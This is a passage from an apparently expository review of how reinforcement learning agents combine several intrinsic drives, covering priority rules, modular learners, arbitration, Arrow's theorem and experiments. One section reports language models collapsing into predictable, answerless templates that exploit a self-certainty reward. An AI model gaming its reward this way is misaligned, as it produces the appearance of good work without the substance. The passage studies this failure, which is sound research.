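The best-known ranking of human drives is the hierarchy the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943. Physiological needs come first, followed by safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation (realising one's potential). Love is a social drive and esteem includes a desire for achievement, so the ten-hour example, which puts company before mastery, roughly follows his order. He discussed curiosity separately, partly because people need knowledge to satisfy their other needs.

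Maslow didn't mean the order strictly. He illustrated this with an imagined average person whose needs were 85%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 10% satisfied, from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top. Strict priority with thresholds would rarely produce this pattern. When each activity serves one drive, as in the ten-hour example, at most one drive with a threshold is partly satisfied. Drives with higher priority have reached their thresholds, and those with lower priority get nothing. The gradual decline in Maslow's example looks more like diminishing returns with unequal weights.

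Evidence on well-being also gives little support to a strict order. In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed surveys from 123 countries and found that people tend to meet basic needs first, but that the order in which needs are met has little effect on how much each contributes to well-being, so a hungry person still benefits from having friends. Maslow's hierarchy is therefore a reasonable guide to which drives should have higher thresholds, but a poor reason to suspend lower-priority drives until the others are satisfied.

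### Safety above curiosity

The case for strict priority is much stronger when the top drive protects against something irreversible. Under a weighted sum, an interesting enough discovery justifies any risk. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the two rules in a task where the agent can take a short cut through a dangerous area. The agent accepts some danger for a shorter route under their penalty method, which is a weighted sum, but goes around the area under strict priority. Skalse and colleagues add that strict priority finds the safest achievable behaviour without the designer having to know in advance how safe that is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar argument for putting shutdown instructions ahead of whatever task a robot is doing.

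The same paper points out that driving a car always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives literal priority to "do not kill" can't drive to fetch a coffee. Such a rule would restrict curiosity more than most drives, because exploring unfamiliar places exposes the agent to unfamiliar risks. An agent that minimises risk before anything else would stay on its charger. The value-based agent that was safest in the grid world but earned nothing may have learned something similar.

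Treating very small risks as zero lets curiosity influence some decisions, but the designer must apply the limit to the total risk over the agent's lifetime. A risk of one in a million per step adds up to almost 10% over 100,000 steps. The per-step slack in Tercan and Prabhu's maze accumulates in the same way. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during learning, when a curious agent does most of its exploring.

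Strict priority therefore suits a few drives with clear limits that the agent can reach, such as keeping the battery above 20% or obeying a shutdown instruction. A second paper titled *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), on self-driving cars, argues that ranking every objective is too rigid, and its method lets the designer leave some unranked. An agent could put safety above both curiosity and mastery without ranking those two against each other. The designer would still need a rule for trading curiosity against mastery, such as a sum with diminishing returns.

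## Separate learners for separate drives

To weigh curiosity against mastery, an agent needs to estimate how much of each drive's reward an action will lead to. One design gives each drive its own learner, a program that observes every action the agent takes but receives only that drive's reward. At each step, every learner estimates the value of each available action, and an arbitration rule uses these estimates to choose one action.

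Giving each drive its own learner can make each learner's problem much smaller. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that must find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 situations. If one learner finds food and another avoids the wolf, each has to track only the rabbit and one other position, which leaves 25² = 625 situations.

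### When action values add up

The simplest arbitration rule adds the learners' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If all the values describe the same policy $\pi$ and share a discount factor, the total is exact:

$$\sum_j w_j Q_j^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_j w_j r_{j,t}\right] = Q_\Sigma^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q_j^\pi$ is the action value for drive $j$, and $Q_\Sigma^\pi$ is the value a single learner would calculate from the summed reward. Suppose turning left brings a curiosity reward of 2 immediately and a social reward of 1 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the curiosity learner's value is 2 and the social learner's is 0.81, which add up to 2.81. A single learner that received the summed rewards of 2, 0 and 1 would calculate the same total.

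But separate learners usually don't evaluate the same policy. Q-learning moves each value towards $r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')$, as if drive $j$ alone would choose the next action. With positive weights,

$$\sum_j w_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j w_j Q_j(s',a')$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every drive. Otherwise, the total is too high.

### The agent that waits forever

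Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can get stuck when it chooses actions by adding its learners' values. An agent stands between two goals, each one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. One goal is worth 1 to the curiosity learner and the other is worth 1 to the social learner, so moving to either has a total value of 1. If the agent waits, each learner's estimate assumes that the agent will move to that learner's goal at the next step, which is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting has a total value of 1.8, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again and never reaches either goal.

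Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss could save the donkey but wouldn't help the agent, because waiting scores strictly higher than either goal. If the goals are worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent waits whenever $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$ is greater than both. At a discount factor of 0.9, it waits unless one reward is at least nine times the other. A large mismatch in scale, which in other settings lets one drive dominate, would here make the agent pursue the larger reward instead of waiting.

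The example depends on the agent being able to collect only one of the rewards. If it could collect one and then walk back for the other, moving would be worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, slightly more than waiting. But with three goals, the agent can get stuck even when it could collect them all. Suppose each goal is two steps away in a different direction, so that a step towards one is a step away from the other two. Waiting is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, and moving is worth 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358.

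Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 removes both traps. More generally, Laroche and colleagues proved that an agent can't get stuck in this way if it can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 1/3, and a reward ten steps away then counts for less than 0.002% of its value.

They saw the trap in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with two ghosts that moved at random and 75 possible fruit positions, each with its own learner. With a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but it did worse when the researchers added noise to the rewards, which made the small discounted rewards from distant fruit hard to detect.

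Even so, values that are wrong in this way can be easier to learn. In another test, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on the exact values of 1,000 states of a fruit-collecting task. Exact values for the summed reward would have produced better play than exact values from separate learners. But with so few examples, the network played better when it learned the separate learners' values, except at discount factors close to 1.

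### Learning from what the agent does

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already proposed a repair. They kept the sum but trained each learner with Sarsa, an algorithm that uses the agent's actual next action $a'$ instead of the learner's favourite:

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma Q_j(s',a') - Q_j(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the two-goal example, if the agent keeps waiting, its next action is also to wait and it receives no reward, so both learners' values for waiting fall towards zero. Moving to a goal is still worth 1, and the agent soon moves to one. For example, once it reliably moves to the curiosity goal, waiting first is worth 0.9 to the curiosity learner and 0 to the social learner, so waiting is worth less in total than moving straight to the goal.

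Laroche and colleagues proved that learners that evaluate the agent's actual policy converge to the optimal policy for the summed reward, provided that each learner observes the full state. Without the full state, a learner can't always predict what the agent will do; the rabbit's food learner, for example, can't predict when the wolf will force a detour. In Pac-Boy, each learner observed only Pac-Boy's position and its own fruit, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the agent still learned to play almost perfectly.

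Another way to make the values consistent is for every learner to assume that the agent will act at random. The values then add up exactly, and the agent can't get stuck waiting. But Laroche and colleagues found that this made Pac-Boy too timid near ghosts, because an agent moving at random beside a ghost often runs into it, and Pac-Boy rarely ate all the fruit.

Russell and Zimdars's fix makes the learners' values consistent, but the agent still maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. In the ten-hour example with equal weights, an agent that adds the values of three Sarsa learners will explore for all 10 hours. Separate learners can prevent this kind of corner solution only if the arbitration rule does something other than add their values.

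### Other arbitration rules

Suppose the learners report these values for four places the agent could go:

| Place | Curiosity | Mastery | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Workshop | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Kitchen | 7 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Courtyard | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

If the agent adds the drives' values, it chooses the courtyard, which is not the best option for any single drive. If it follows only the drive with the highest value, it chooses the attic, even though another place would be nearly as good for curiosity.

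Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, had learners compete for control, with the one that has the most to lose winning. Action values make this possible because, as Humphrys explained in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, they show how much a learner will suffer if the agent does something else. If learner $i$ prefers action $a_i$ and the agent takes learner $k$'s preferred action $a_k$, the loss is

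$$W_i = Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a_k)$$

In the table, if another learner chooses, curiosity can lose at most 3, mastery 4 and company 6. Company could lose the most, so the agent goes to the kitchen, which is company's favourite. This rule overrides curiosity when curiosity would lose little, but it cannot select the courtyard because the courtyard is no learner's favourite.

It also avoids the waiting trap, since waiting is not the highest-valued action for any learner. With three goals, the agent heads for one and keeps going, because after the first step the learner for the nearest goal would lose 0.19 if the agent turned back, while each of the others would lose only about 0.15 if it continued.

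None of these rules solves the problem of scale. If the programmer multiplies the curiosity reward by 10, all three send the agent to the attic.

Palm and Schwenker (2019), in *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations*, suggest multiplying each drive's value by an urgency, $w_i$, that changes with time. In one of their simplest versions,

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = a - b\, r_i(t)$$

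Each drive's urgency grows at a constant rate $a$ and falls by $b$ for each unit of reward. It stays level only if the drive's average reward is $a/b$, so the designer in effect sets a target reward rate for each drive.

In the ten-hour example, suppose the target is 0.545 units an hour for every drive, and the drive with the largest product of urgency and hourly yield determines the next activity. In the long run, the agent spends 1.82 of every 10 hours exploring, 2.73 practising and 5.45 in company, the same split as under maximin. If the yield of company then falls to 0.1, the time spent in company rises to 9.23 hours under maximin, but only to about 5.6 under the urgency rule. The urgencies of curiosity and mastery also rise when the agent neglects them, so the social drive can't take over completely.

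### The argument from Arrow's theorem

In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) argued that no arbitration rule can be ideal. They treated the learners as voters and applied a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no voting rule for three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Simpkins and Isbell give the conditions for an arbitration rule, which come to this:

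- Universality: the rule works for any set of learners.
- Unanimity: if every learner prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two actions doesn't depend on any third action.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one learner's values by a positive number doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no learner always gets its way.

According to the argument, no rule satisfies all five conditions if the agent has at least three actions. Adding the values fails scale invariance. Rescaling each learner's values to run from 0 to 1 in every state fixes this but fails independence. Suppose the curiosity learner assigns 10 to the attic, 8 to the kitchen and 0 to the cellar, while the company learner assigns them 0, 1 and 0. After rescaling, the totals are 1 for the attic and 1.8 for the kitchen. If the company learner's value for the cellar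 drops to −9, the attic's total rises to 1.9 and the kitchen's stays at 1.8. The agent then switches from the kitchen to the attic, although the only value that changed was for the cellar, which it chooses in neither case.

This matters less if a designer doesn't need every condition. Universality is easy to give up, because a designer has particular drives in mind. Suppose an agent must decide how far to roam from its charger, and each of its three drives has a preferred distance and ranks other distances lower the further they are from it. Choosing the middle of the three preferred distances then satisfies the other four conditions. Simpkins and Isbell value independence partly because it stops a learner from influencing the choice by misreporting its preferences. Misreporting is a serious concern with human voters, but a learner trained only to predict its own reward has no incentive to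 do it.

Scale invariance, as stated, is also too weak for the impossibility result. If all values are positive, an arbitrator can multiply the learners' values for each action and choose the action with the highest product. Multiplying one learner's values by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the choice stays the same, and the rule meets the other conditions too. Arrow's result applies if adding a constant to one learner's values must also leave the choice unchanged. The product rule doesn't meet this condition. If two actions have values of 1 and 4 for curiosity and 3 and 1 for company, the second wins by 4 to 3, but adding 10 to both curiosity values makes the first win by 33 to 14.

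The argument is strongest when different programmers write the learners and nobody has compared their rewards, which is the case Bhat and colleagues and Simpkins and Isbell considered. A designer who is willing to say how many units of company one bit of information is worth can drop scale invariance, and a weighted sum then meets the other four conditions. So, as with Harsanyi's weights, someone has to decide how the drives compare. The theorem also covers only rules that depend on the current values, so it doesn't apply to an arbitrator that lets the drives take turns.

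### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues recommended giving up non-dictatorship by adding a "benevolent dictator", a separate arbitrator that decides which learner to follow. Simpkins and Isbell built one, Arbi-Q, which learns from its own reward. In the rabbit's world, the arbitrator chose a learner at each step, and the rabbit took that learner's preferred action. The arbitrator received a reward of 1 when the rabbit found food, 0 when it met the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

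The researchers compared Arbi-Q with an agent that adds the values of its Sarsa learners. The two methods scored similarly when both learners had similar reward scales. When the researchers multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by 10, the additive agent's score dropped and Arbi-Q's did not. This fairly demonstrates robustness to scale, although Arbi-Q's arbitrator trained on the same score used to judge both methods, while the additive agent never saw it.

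Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Complex Domains*, also judge learners by an overall reward. Their agent follows the policy whose reward best agrees with the overall reward in the current situation. They measure agreement by counting how many pairs of actions both rewards rank in the same order, so the size of the rewards doesn't matter. For example, a simulated rover might approach another rover when that would bring it to a site they could observe together, and otherwise head directly for a site.

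Both methods need an overall score, as Agent57's selector does, so the designer of an agent with only intrinsic rewards still has to decide how much weight to give each drive.

### Four bodily needs

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison of one learner with several. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. It had four internal levels, one for each resource, which could represent needs such as food or water. Each level started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Stepping onto a square raised each level by the amount of the matching resource there, and every level fell by 0.004 per step. Resources never ran out, but an agent that stayed in one corner would let its other three levels fall. Each agent learned over a single life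 of 30,000 steps.

One version had a single Q-learning network, rewarded for reducing the homeostatic drive function over all four levels. The modular version had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one level. Both versions had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and received the nearby resources and all four levels as inputs. The modular agent added its networks' action values and took the action with the highest total, so the experiment compares combining the drives in the reward with combining them in the action values.

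Both agents began by acting at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions to 1%. The single network did better when this period was longer, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks even when the period lasted one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network helps the others explore, because an agent that goes to one corner for water also learns what else is there. Palm and Schwenker had made the same point about agents with several drives.

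Halfway through the agents' lives, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single network's became unsettled and didn't clearly recover.

The rewards may explain part of this difference. With the paper's exponents, the single network's reward was the fall in $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^4}$, where $d_i$ is the distance of level $i$ from its set point, and each module's reward was the fall in its own level's $d_i^2$. A level stuck at 20 is 15 units from its set point. If another level is 1 unit below its set point, correcting it gives its module a reward of 1, but by the published formula it gives the single network only $\sqrt{15^4 + 1} - 15^2$, or about 0.002. The single network may have lost control of the other levels because correcting them gave it almost no reward to learn from. The same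 can happen to any homeostatic agent with a need it can't meet.

The choice of discount factor also helped the modular agent. Dulberg and colleagues set it to 0.5 for both agents because the single network performed best at that value. The modules used Q-learning, which overestimates the value of waiting when drives disagree. A discount factor of 0.5 is low enough to rule out both the two-goal and the three-goal trap, but at 0.9 the modular agent might have got stuck.

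The group's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), used a wider range of environments. It reports that modular agents coped better with changing surroundings and kept their levels balanced as the number of needs grew, and attributes this to the exploration that comes from having several drives and to more efficient representations inside the networks. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the reward, one could train a single network on the sum of the modules' rewards and compare it with modular agents that use Q-learning and Sarsa at several discount factors.

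## Experiments that combine curiosity, mastery and other non-social rewards

The drives in Dulberg and colleagues' agent were all of the same kind, each keeping an internal level near its set point. Experiments that mix different kinds of reward often report only how well the trained agent performs a task. A high score doesn't show that the drives were balanced, because one drive alone may have produced it. Only a few experiments also compare how much each reward contributes to learning, measure each drive's return, or remove the drives one at a time.

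### Information gain and empowerment

*From Curiosity to Competence* combined information gain with empowerment. The agent was placed in a grid world with solid floor, walls, ice and lava. At each step it could move forward, turn left or turn right. Its moves had random results on ice, and lava ended the episode. It started in a corner and had to go through a narrow gap between walls and lava to get out. It could then reach a larger area by a short route across the ice or a longer, reliable one.

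The first agent was tabular, meaning it kept a separate entry for every position and direction. It learned what its actions did by counting their results. The researchers rewarded it for novelty, information gain or empowerment alone, for the unweighted sum of information gain and empowerment, or for the product of those two. They ran each version for 10,000 steps and repeated this five times.

With information gain alone, the agent discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict what would happen on the ice and slipped into the lava. With empowerment alone, it never died because it never left its starting state. With the sum of the two rewards, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its moves there. The sum gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

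These two rewards complement each other partly because empowerment is the same on any solid floor the agent knows well. The three actions always lead to three different states there, since turning changes the agent's direction, and moving forward changes its position or, if a wall is in the way, changes nothing. Empowerment is therefore $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, and an agent that seeks only empowerment gains nothing by moving from one such square to another. Empowerment is lower on ice, where the result of an action is harder to predict.

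The agent learns a reliable move from one or two observations but needs many to estimate the odds on ice, so ice offers information gain for longest. When the program adds empowerment to information gain, empowerment contributes the same amount on all familiar floor, so information gain determines where the agent goes. On ice, the drop in empowerment offsets the reward for whatever the agent could still learn. If the agent's value estimates treat lava as the end of all reward, as is usual, an agent that falls in also loses the empowerment it would have gone on collecting, so empowerment acts as a bonus for staying alive.

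The mixture thus behaves a little like a ranking in which control comes first and curiosity breaks ties, although nobody specified one. This depends on the environment. If one room had a dozen levers and the others had none, empowerment would differ between squares of solid floor, and the agent might stay near the levers after its information gain had faded.

The comparison also shows the effect of removing each reward. The agent took fatal risks without empowerment and stayed where it was without information gain. With both rewards, neither drive dominated its behaviour. But the researchers didn't vary the weights or measure what each reward contributed to learning, so the experiment doesn't show how far the weights could change before one drive dominated. With a large enough weight on empowerment, the agent would probably stay at the start again, because squares it has never tried look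 uncontrollable.

The second agent, Dreamer, learned its own world model from images, and both rewards were approximations. Information gain was the difference between the model's prediction and its interpretation of the next image. The program calculated empowerment for random actions, because finding the best distribution over actions would have taken too much computation. With empowerment alone, Dreamer explored the whole starting room but never got through the gap. Combining the rewards helped in the same way as before, but less. The paper does not give the number of Dreamer runs.

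The researchers then trained Dreamer on intrinsic rewards in four kinds of simpler grid, with or without hazards and with or without randomness. Afterwards, they tested it in new grids of the same kind with only a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable grids, and empowerment worked best in random ones. In one random grid, the agent that sought information gain fixated on walls that moved at random and rarely reached the goal. In predictable grids, the agent that sought empowerment tended to stay in open areas far from obstacles.

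The sum and the product generally did at least as well as either reward alone. This second test measured only task performance, so it can't show whether one reward dominated the other. The results do suggest that mixing the two is sensible when a designer doesn't know how random the agent's environment will be.

### Sum, product, rotation and maximum

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, compared more rules on a much larger scale. Their framework, HIRE, turns $n$ intrinsic rewards $I^1_t, \ldots, I^n_t$ into one number at each step $t$ in one of four ways:

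- The sum is $\sum_i w_i I^i_t$, with a weight $w_i$ for each reward.
- The product is $\prod_i I^i_t$.
- Rotation pays one reward per step and works through them in turn, so the agent receives $I^i_t$ with $i = t \bmod n$.
- The maximum pays only the largest of the rewards at that step.

The program multiplies the result by an overall weight, which can shrink during training, and adds it to the task reward.

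All four component rewards encourage exploration, so the study combines types of curiosity and leaves out mastery. Two of them are prediction error and the two-factor novelty reward from Never Give Up. The third, RE3, rewards observations that are far from their nearest neighbours among earlier ones. The fourth, E3B, extends visit counts within an episode to observations that never repeat exactly. Yuan and colleagues tested every pair, every set of three and all four together, which makes 11 combinations for each rule. They ran each combination five times in each of eight grid worlds from MiniGrid and eight video games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically.

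The table shows how often each type of reward ranked near the top in the published rankings. An entry is one combination of rewards in one environment.

| Rule | Entries | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five | Share of entries in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 176 | 10 | 39 | 22% |
| Product | 176 | 3 | 19 | 11% |
| Maximum | 176 | 2 | 9 | 5% |
| Sum | 176 | 1 | 7 | 4% |
| One intrinsic reward | 64 | 0 | 6 | 9% |
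| Task reward alone | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Rotation did best by a wide margin. A mixture ranked first in every environment, but this is weak evidence for mixing, because each environment had 44 mixtures and only four single rewards. The share of entries that reached the top five, shown in the last column, is a fairer comparison. If rankings were random, that share would be about 10%. Single rewards came close to that, and sums reached the top five less than half as often as single rewards.

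Yuan and colleagues describe the sum's average performance as moderate and dependent on the task. In MiniGrid, it accounted for about 22% of the top 20 places, which is what chance would give it. The product did worse on average in MiniGrid, especially where the agent had to complete several steps in order, but it produced the best result in two Procgen games.

Yuan and colleagues attribute rotation's success to the agent attending to different motivations in turn, but their agents had no memory and could not tell from the current observation which reward was due. To these agents, an action was therefore worth roughly the mean of the $n$ rewards, so on average rotation gave them almost the same objective as an equally weighted sum, scaled down by a factor of $n$.

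Rotation may have done better than summing partly because it gave the agent a smaller curiosity reward. Yuan and colleagues chose one overall weight for each benchmark, 0.25 for MiniGrid and 0.1 for Procgen. If the weights inside the sum were all 1, a sum of three rewards had about three times as much influence relative to the task reward as a rotation of the same three. Testing the sum divided by $n$, the number of rewards, would settle whether this difference mattered.

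Rotating the rewards can prevent a corner solution, but only if the agent's state includes the current turn. In the ten-hour example, suppose the program rewards only curiosity in the first hour, only mastery in the second and only the social drive in the third, then repeats the cycle. An agent that can tell which turn it is explores for four hours, practises for three and socialises for three. An agent that can't faces average yields of 1 for exploring, 0.67 for practising and 0.33 for socialising, so it explores for all 10 hours. The turns would also have to be long enough for the agent to get from one activity to the next.

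Using the product or the maximum of the rewards doesn't produce balance in that example either. Each hour yields a reward for only one drive, so the product of the hourly rewards is zero whatever the agent does. (Multiplying the totals at the end would give the same plan as adding their logarithms.) Under the maximum, the agent always explores, because exploring gives the highest reward, 3 an hour.

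Adding more rewards helped only up to a point. In MiniGrid, rotating among the rewards or taking their maximum worked better as the number of rewards grew, while summing or multiplying them showed no clear benefit. Sets of three rewards tended to do best there. In Procgen, pairs were generally better, and extra rewards reduced performance in games such as Dodgeball and Chaser. Yuan and colleagues suggest that too many rewards confuse the agent's priorities when the environment keeps changing. Each extra reward also slowed training, and they considered three a reasonable limit.

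Yuan and colleagues also trained agents on five Atari games, using only intrinsic rewards for the first 5 million steps and only the game's score for the next 5 million. Mixtures of two or three rewards outperformed single ones. Rotating between rewards and taking their maximum each gave the best result in two games, and summing them gave the best result in one. The mixtures had some advantage because they were the combinations that had done best in the earlier experiments.

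The study doesn't test for dominance, because it reports task scores and not what each reward contributed. It did reduce the most obvious source of signal dominance by normalising each reward before combining them, but it used two different methods. The program used RE3's minimum and maximum to rescale it to between 0 and 1, and divided the other three rewards by their running standard deviations. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, while the other rewards had one of about 1. In an equally weighted sum of RE3 and one uncorrelated reward, RE3 would therefore supply at most a fifth of the variance. Some of the sums may have performed like single rewards for that reason.

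### Two internal rewards in a language model

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured signal dominance directly in *Two is better than one*. They trained language models on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. For each problem, the model wrote seven responses, and a program computed two rewards from these alone.

The first reward, answer agreement, is the share of responses that reach the same final answer. If four responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, they earn 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 respectively. A response without a readable answer earns nothing. The second reward, self-certainty, measures how confidently the model chose each token:

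$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, \pi_t\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is large when the model gives most tokens a very low probability.

Both rewards are intrinsic in the sense used here, because the program computes them without checking whether the answers are right. They are, if anything, close to the opposite of curiosity, since they reward the model for settled answers. But combining them raises the same problems as combining drives.

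Each reward fails in a different way when used alone. With answer agreement, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to 75.0% but later fell from 71.8% to zero within 20 training steps. The model had begun to write long, increasingly random responses that nearly all ended in the same answer. With self-certainty, its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. It ended up repeating a short template that announced a step-by-step solution but never gave an answer. The template earned a high reward because it was highly predictable.

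Joarder and colleagues combined the two rewards by normalising each within its group of seven responses, as GDPO does, and weighting both at 0.5. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K. That model has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement alone | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-certainty alone | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Self-certainty with a regulariser | 72.6% | below 1% |
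| Both rewards | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| Both rewards with a regulariser | 73.0% | 64.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.9% | 73.2% |

With the mixture, the model's accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% for 200 steps, much longer than with either reward alone. But between steps 240 and 260, it dropped from 56.6% to 1.1%. To prevent this collapse, Joarder and colleagues needed a regulariser, an extra term that restrains how the model changes. For each token, the regulariser measures whether the probability and advantage are both unusually high or both unusually low. It then penalises changes to the 2% of tokens where this link is strongest, because earlier research had found that a small fraction of such tokens causes most of the loss of randomness. With both rewards and the regulariser, the model still had 88.9% of its best accuracy after 340 steps.

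The late collapse is a case of behavioural dominance without signal dominance. The two rewards had equal weights and scales, yet the model ended up giving short, template-like responses, which is how self-certainty fails. The definition of answer agreement suggests why the model didn't recover. Once none of the seven responses contains a readable answer, they all earn zero for agreement, so after normalisation agreement gives the model nothing to learn from. Only self-certainty, which still varies between the responses, continues to affect training.

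The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture didn't collapse on GSM8K without the regulariser, keeping 96.2% of its best accuracy. On a harder set of competition problems, it kept only 73.4%, compared with 97.2% with the regulariser. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method was at its best GSM8K accuracy after 240 steps, while self-certainty alone reduced the same model's accuracy to zero.

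To see how much each reward affected learning, Joarder and colleagues split the training objective into one part for each reward and measured how strongly each part affected the probabilities of the response tokens. When they added the rewards first and normalised the total, self-certainty's effect was 10 to 20 times as large as that of answer agreement throughout training. If the two rewards were independent, answer agreement would supply 1% of the variance or less. Normalising each reward separately made the two effects similar in size.

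The difference also affected accuracy. With the regulariser in both cases, adding the rewards before normalising them gave a best accuracy of 69.4% and 46.5% at step 280, compared with 73.0% and 67.2% for normalising them separately. This is good evidence that dominance by one signal does harm. But even adding first did far better than self-certainty with a regulariser and no other reward, which had fallen below 1% by step 280. A reward with a tenth or a twentieth of its partner's influence can apparently still prevent the worst outcome, perhaps because an empty template loses all of its agreement reward.

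Each result comes from a single run, and the weights stayed at 0.5 throughout. Joarder and colleagues report no run with answer agreement and the regulariser but without self-certainty. They show that self-certainty fails as the only reward even with the regulariser, but answer agreement might have done as well alone as it did with self-certainty. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the stability comes from having two rewards.

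### Keeping curiosity from displacing other needs

A language model loses accuracy when one signal dominates, but a robot whose curiosity takes over may run out of power. Al-Husaini and Rolf studied this problem in *Getting Priorities Right* (2022), using an agent that had to maintain its energy and physical health while exploring. Its world was a grid of either 7 by 7 or 7 by 20 squares. Moving used energy, some squares restored energy or health, and others did damage. The agent started in an isolated corner with modest resources, and the best resources were far away, so some exploration was worthwhile.

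The researchers compared a weighted sum with a method called C-MORE, which gives each objective a constant $c_k$ and maximises

$$V = -\sum_k e^{-(V_k - c_k)}$$

Here $V_k$ is the expected future reward for objective $k$. They set $c_k$ to 5 for energy and health and to 0 for curiosity. The formula combines diminishing returns with gradual priority. Suppose energy and curiosity both have a value of 2. A small gain in energy then counts $e^5$ (about 148) times as much as the same gain in curiosity. If curiosity stays at 2, the two gains count equally when energy reaches 7, and above that, curiosity counts for more.

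They ran each method ten times for 100,000 steps in both grids, with energy and health either as separate objectives or added together. With C-MORE, the agent explored reliably while maintaining its energy and health. Under the weighted sum, it explored too much, took unnecessary risks and tended to abandon its basic needs. The experiment directly tests behavioural dominance because its main measure was the total reward for each objective, and curiosity came close to dominating under the weighted sum.

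Curiosity may have dominated partly because its reward was on a larger scale. The formula for the curiosity reward has a ceiling of about 7.9 per step, while the richest squares gave 3 units of energy and 3 of health. With equal weights, an unfamiliar square could therefore be worth more than the best food in the grid. As printed, however, the formula gives every square between 7.5 and 7.9, so the program probably used a different version. An oversized curiosity reward has less effect under C-MORE because of its diminishing returns. The experiment shows that curiosity can dominate a weighted sum. A smaller weight on curiosity might have reduced the problem, but it would not have varied with the agent's needs, and that variation is the main advantage of C-MORE.

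### People and fruit flies

People already combine curiosity with other goals. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked which intrinsic reward best explains what people do. They analysed the choices of 57 people in an environment of 61 states, each shown as an image with three buttons. The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the layout meant that in practice they would find only one of them. Along the way, one button led to a region of 50 states where most moves had random results and there was nothing to win, much like a noisy TV.

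The participants kept returning to the random region. Those whose goal was worth 2 francs had the most reason to look for a better one, and they searched the longest. Their searches didn't get shorter over the last four rounds, although an ideal seeker of information gain would have lost interest. Some participants explored the region even after finding the 4-franc goal, which was the highest prize. They had mostly learned the layout, since 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the entire path to the goal. A model driven by novelty fitted the participants' choices better than models driven by information gain or surprise.

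Neither curiosity nor money completely controlled people's behaviour in this experiment. Novelty drew them away from a reward they knew how to get, but they explored less when that reward was larger. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that the balance depends on how optimistic people are about finding something better. The experiment doesn't show how people combine several intrinsic rewards, because it compared different kinds of curiosity as explanations and didn't include mastery. It also isn't a reason to build agents that seek novelty, since participants earned nothing by persisting in the random region.

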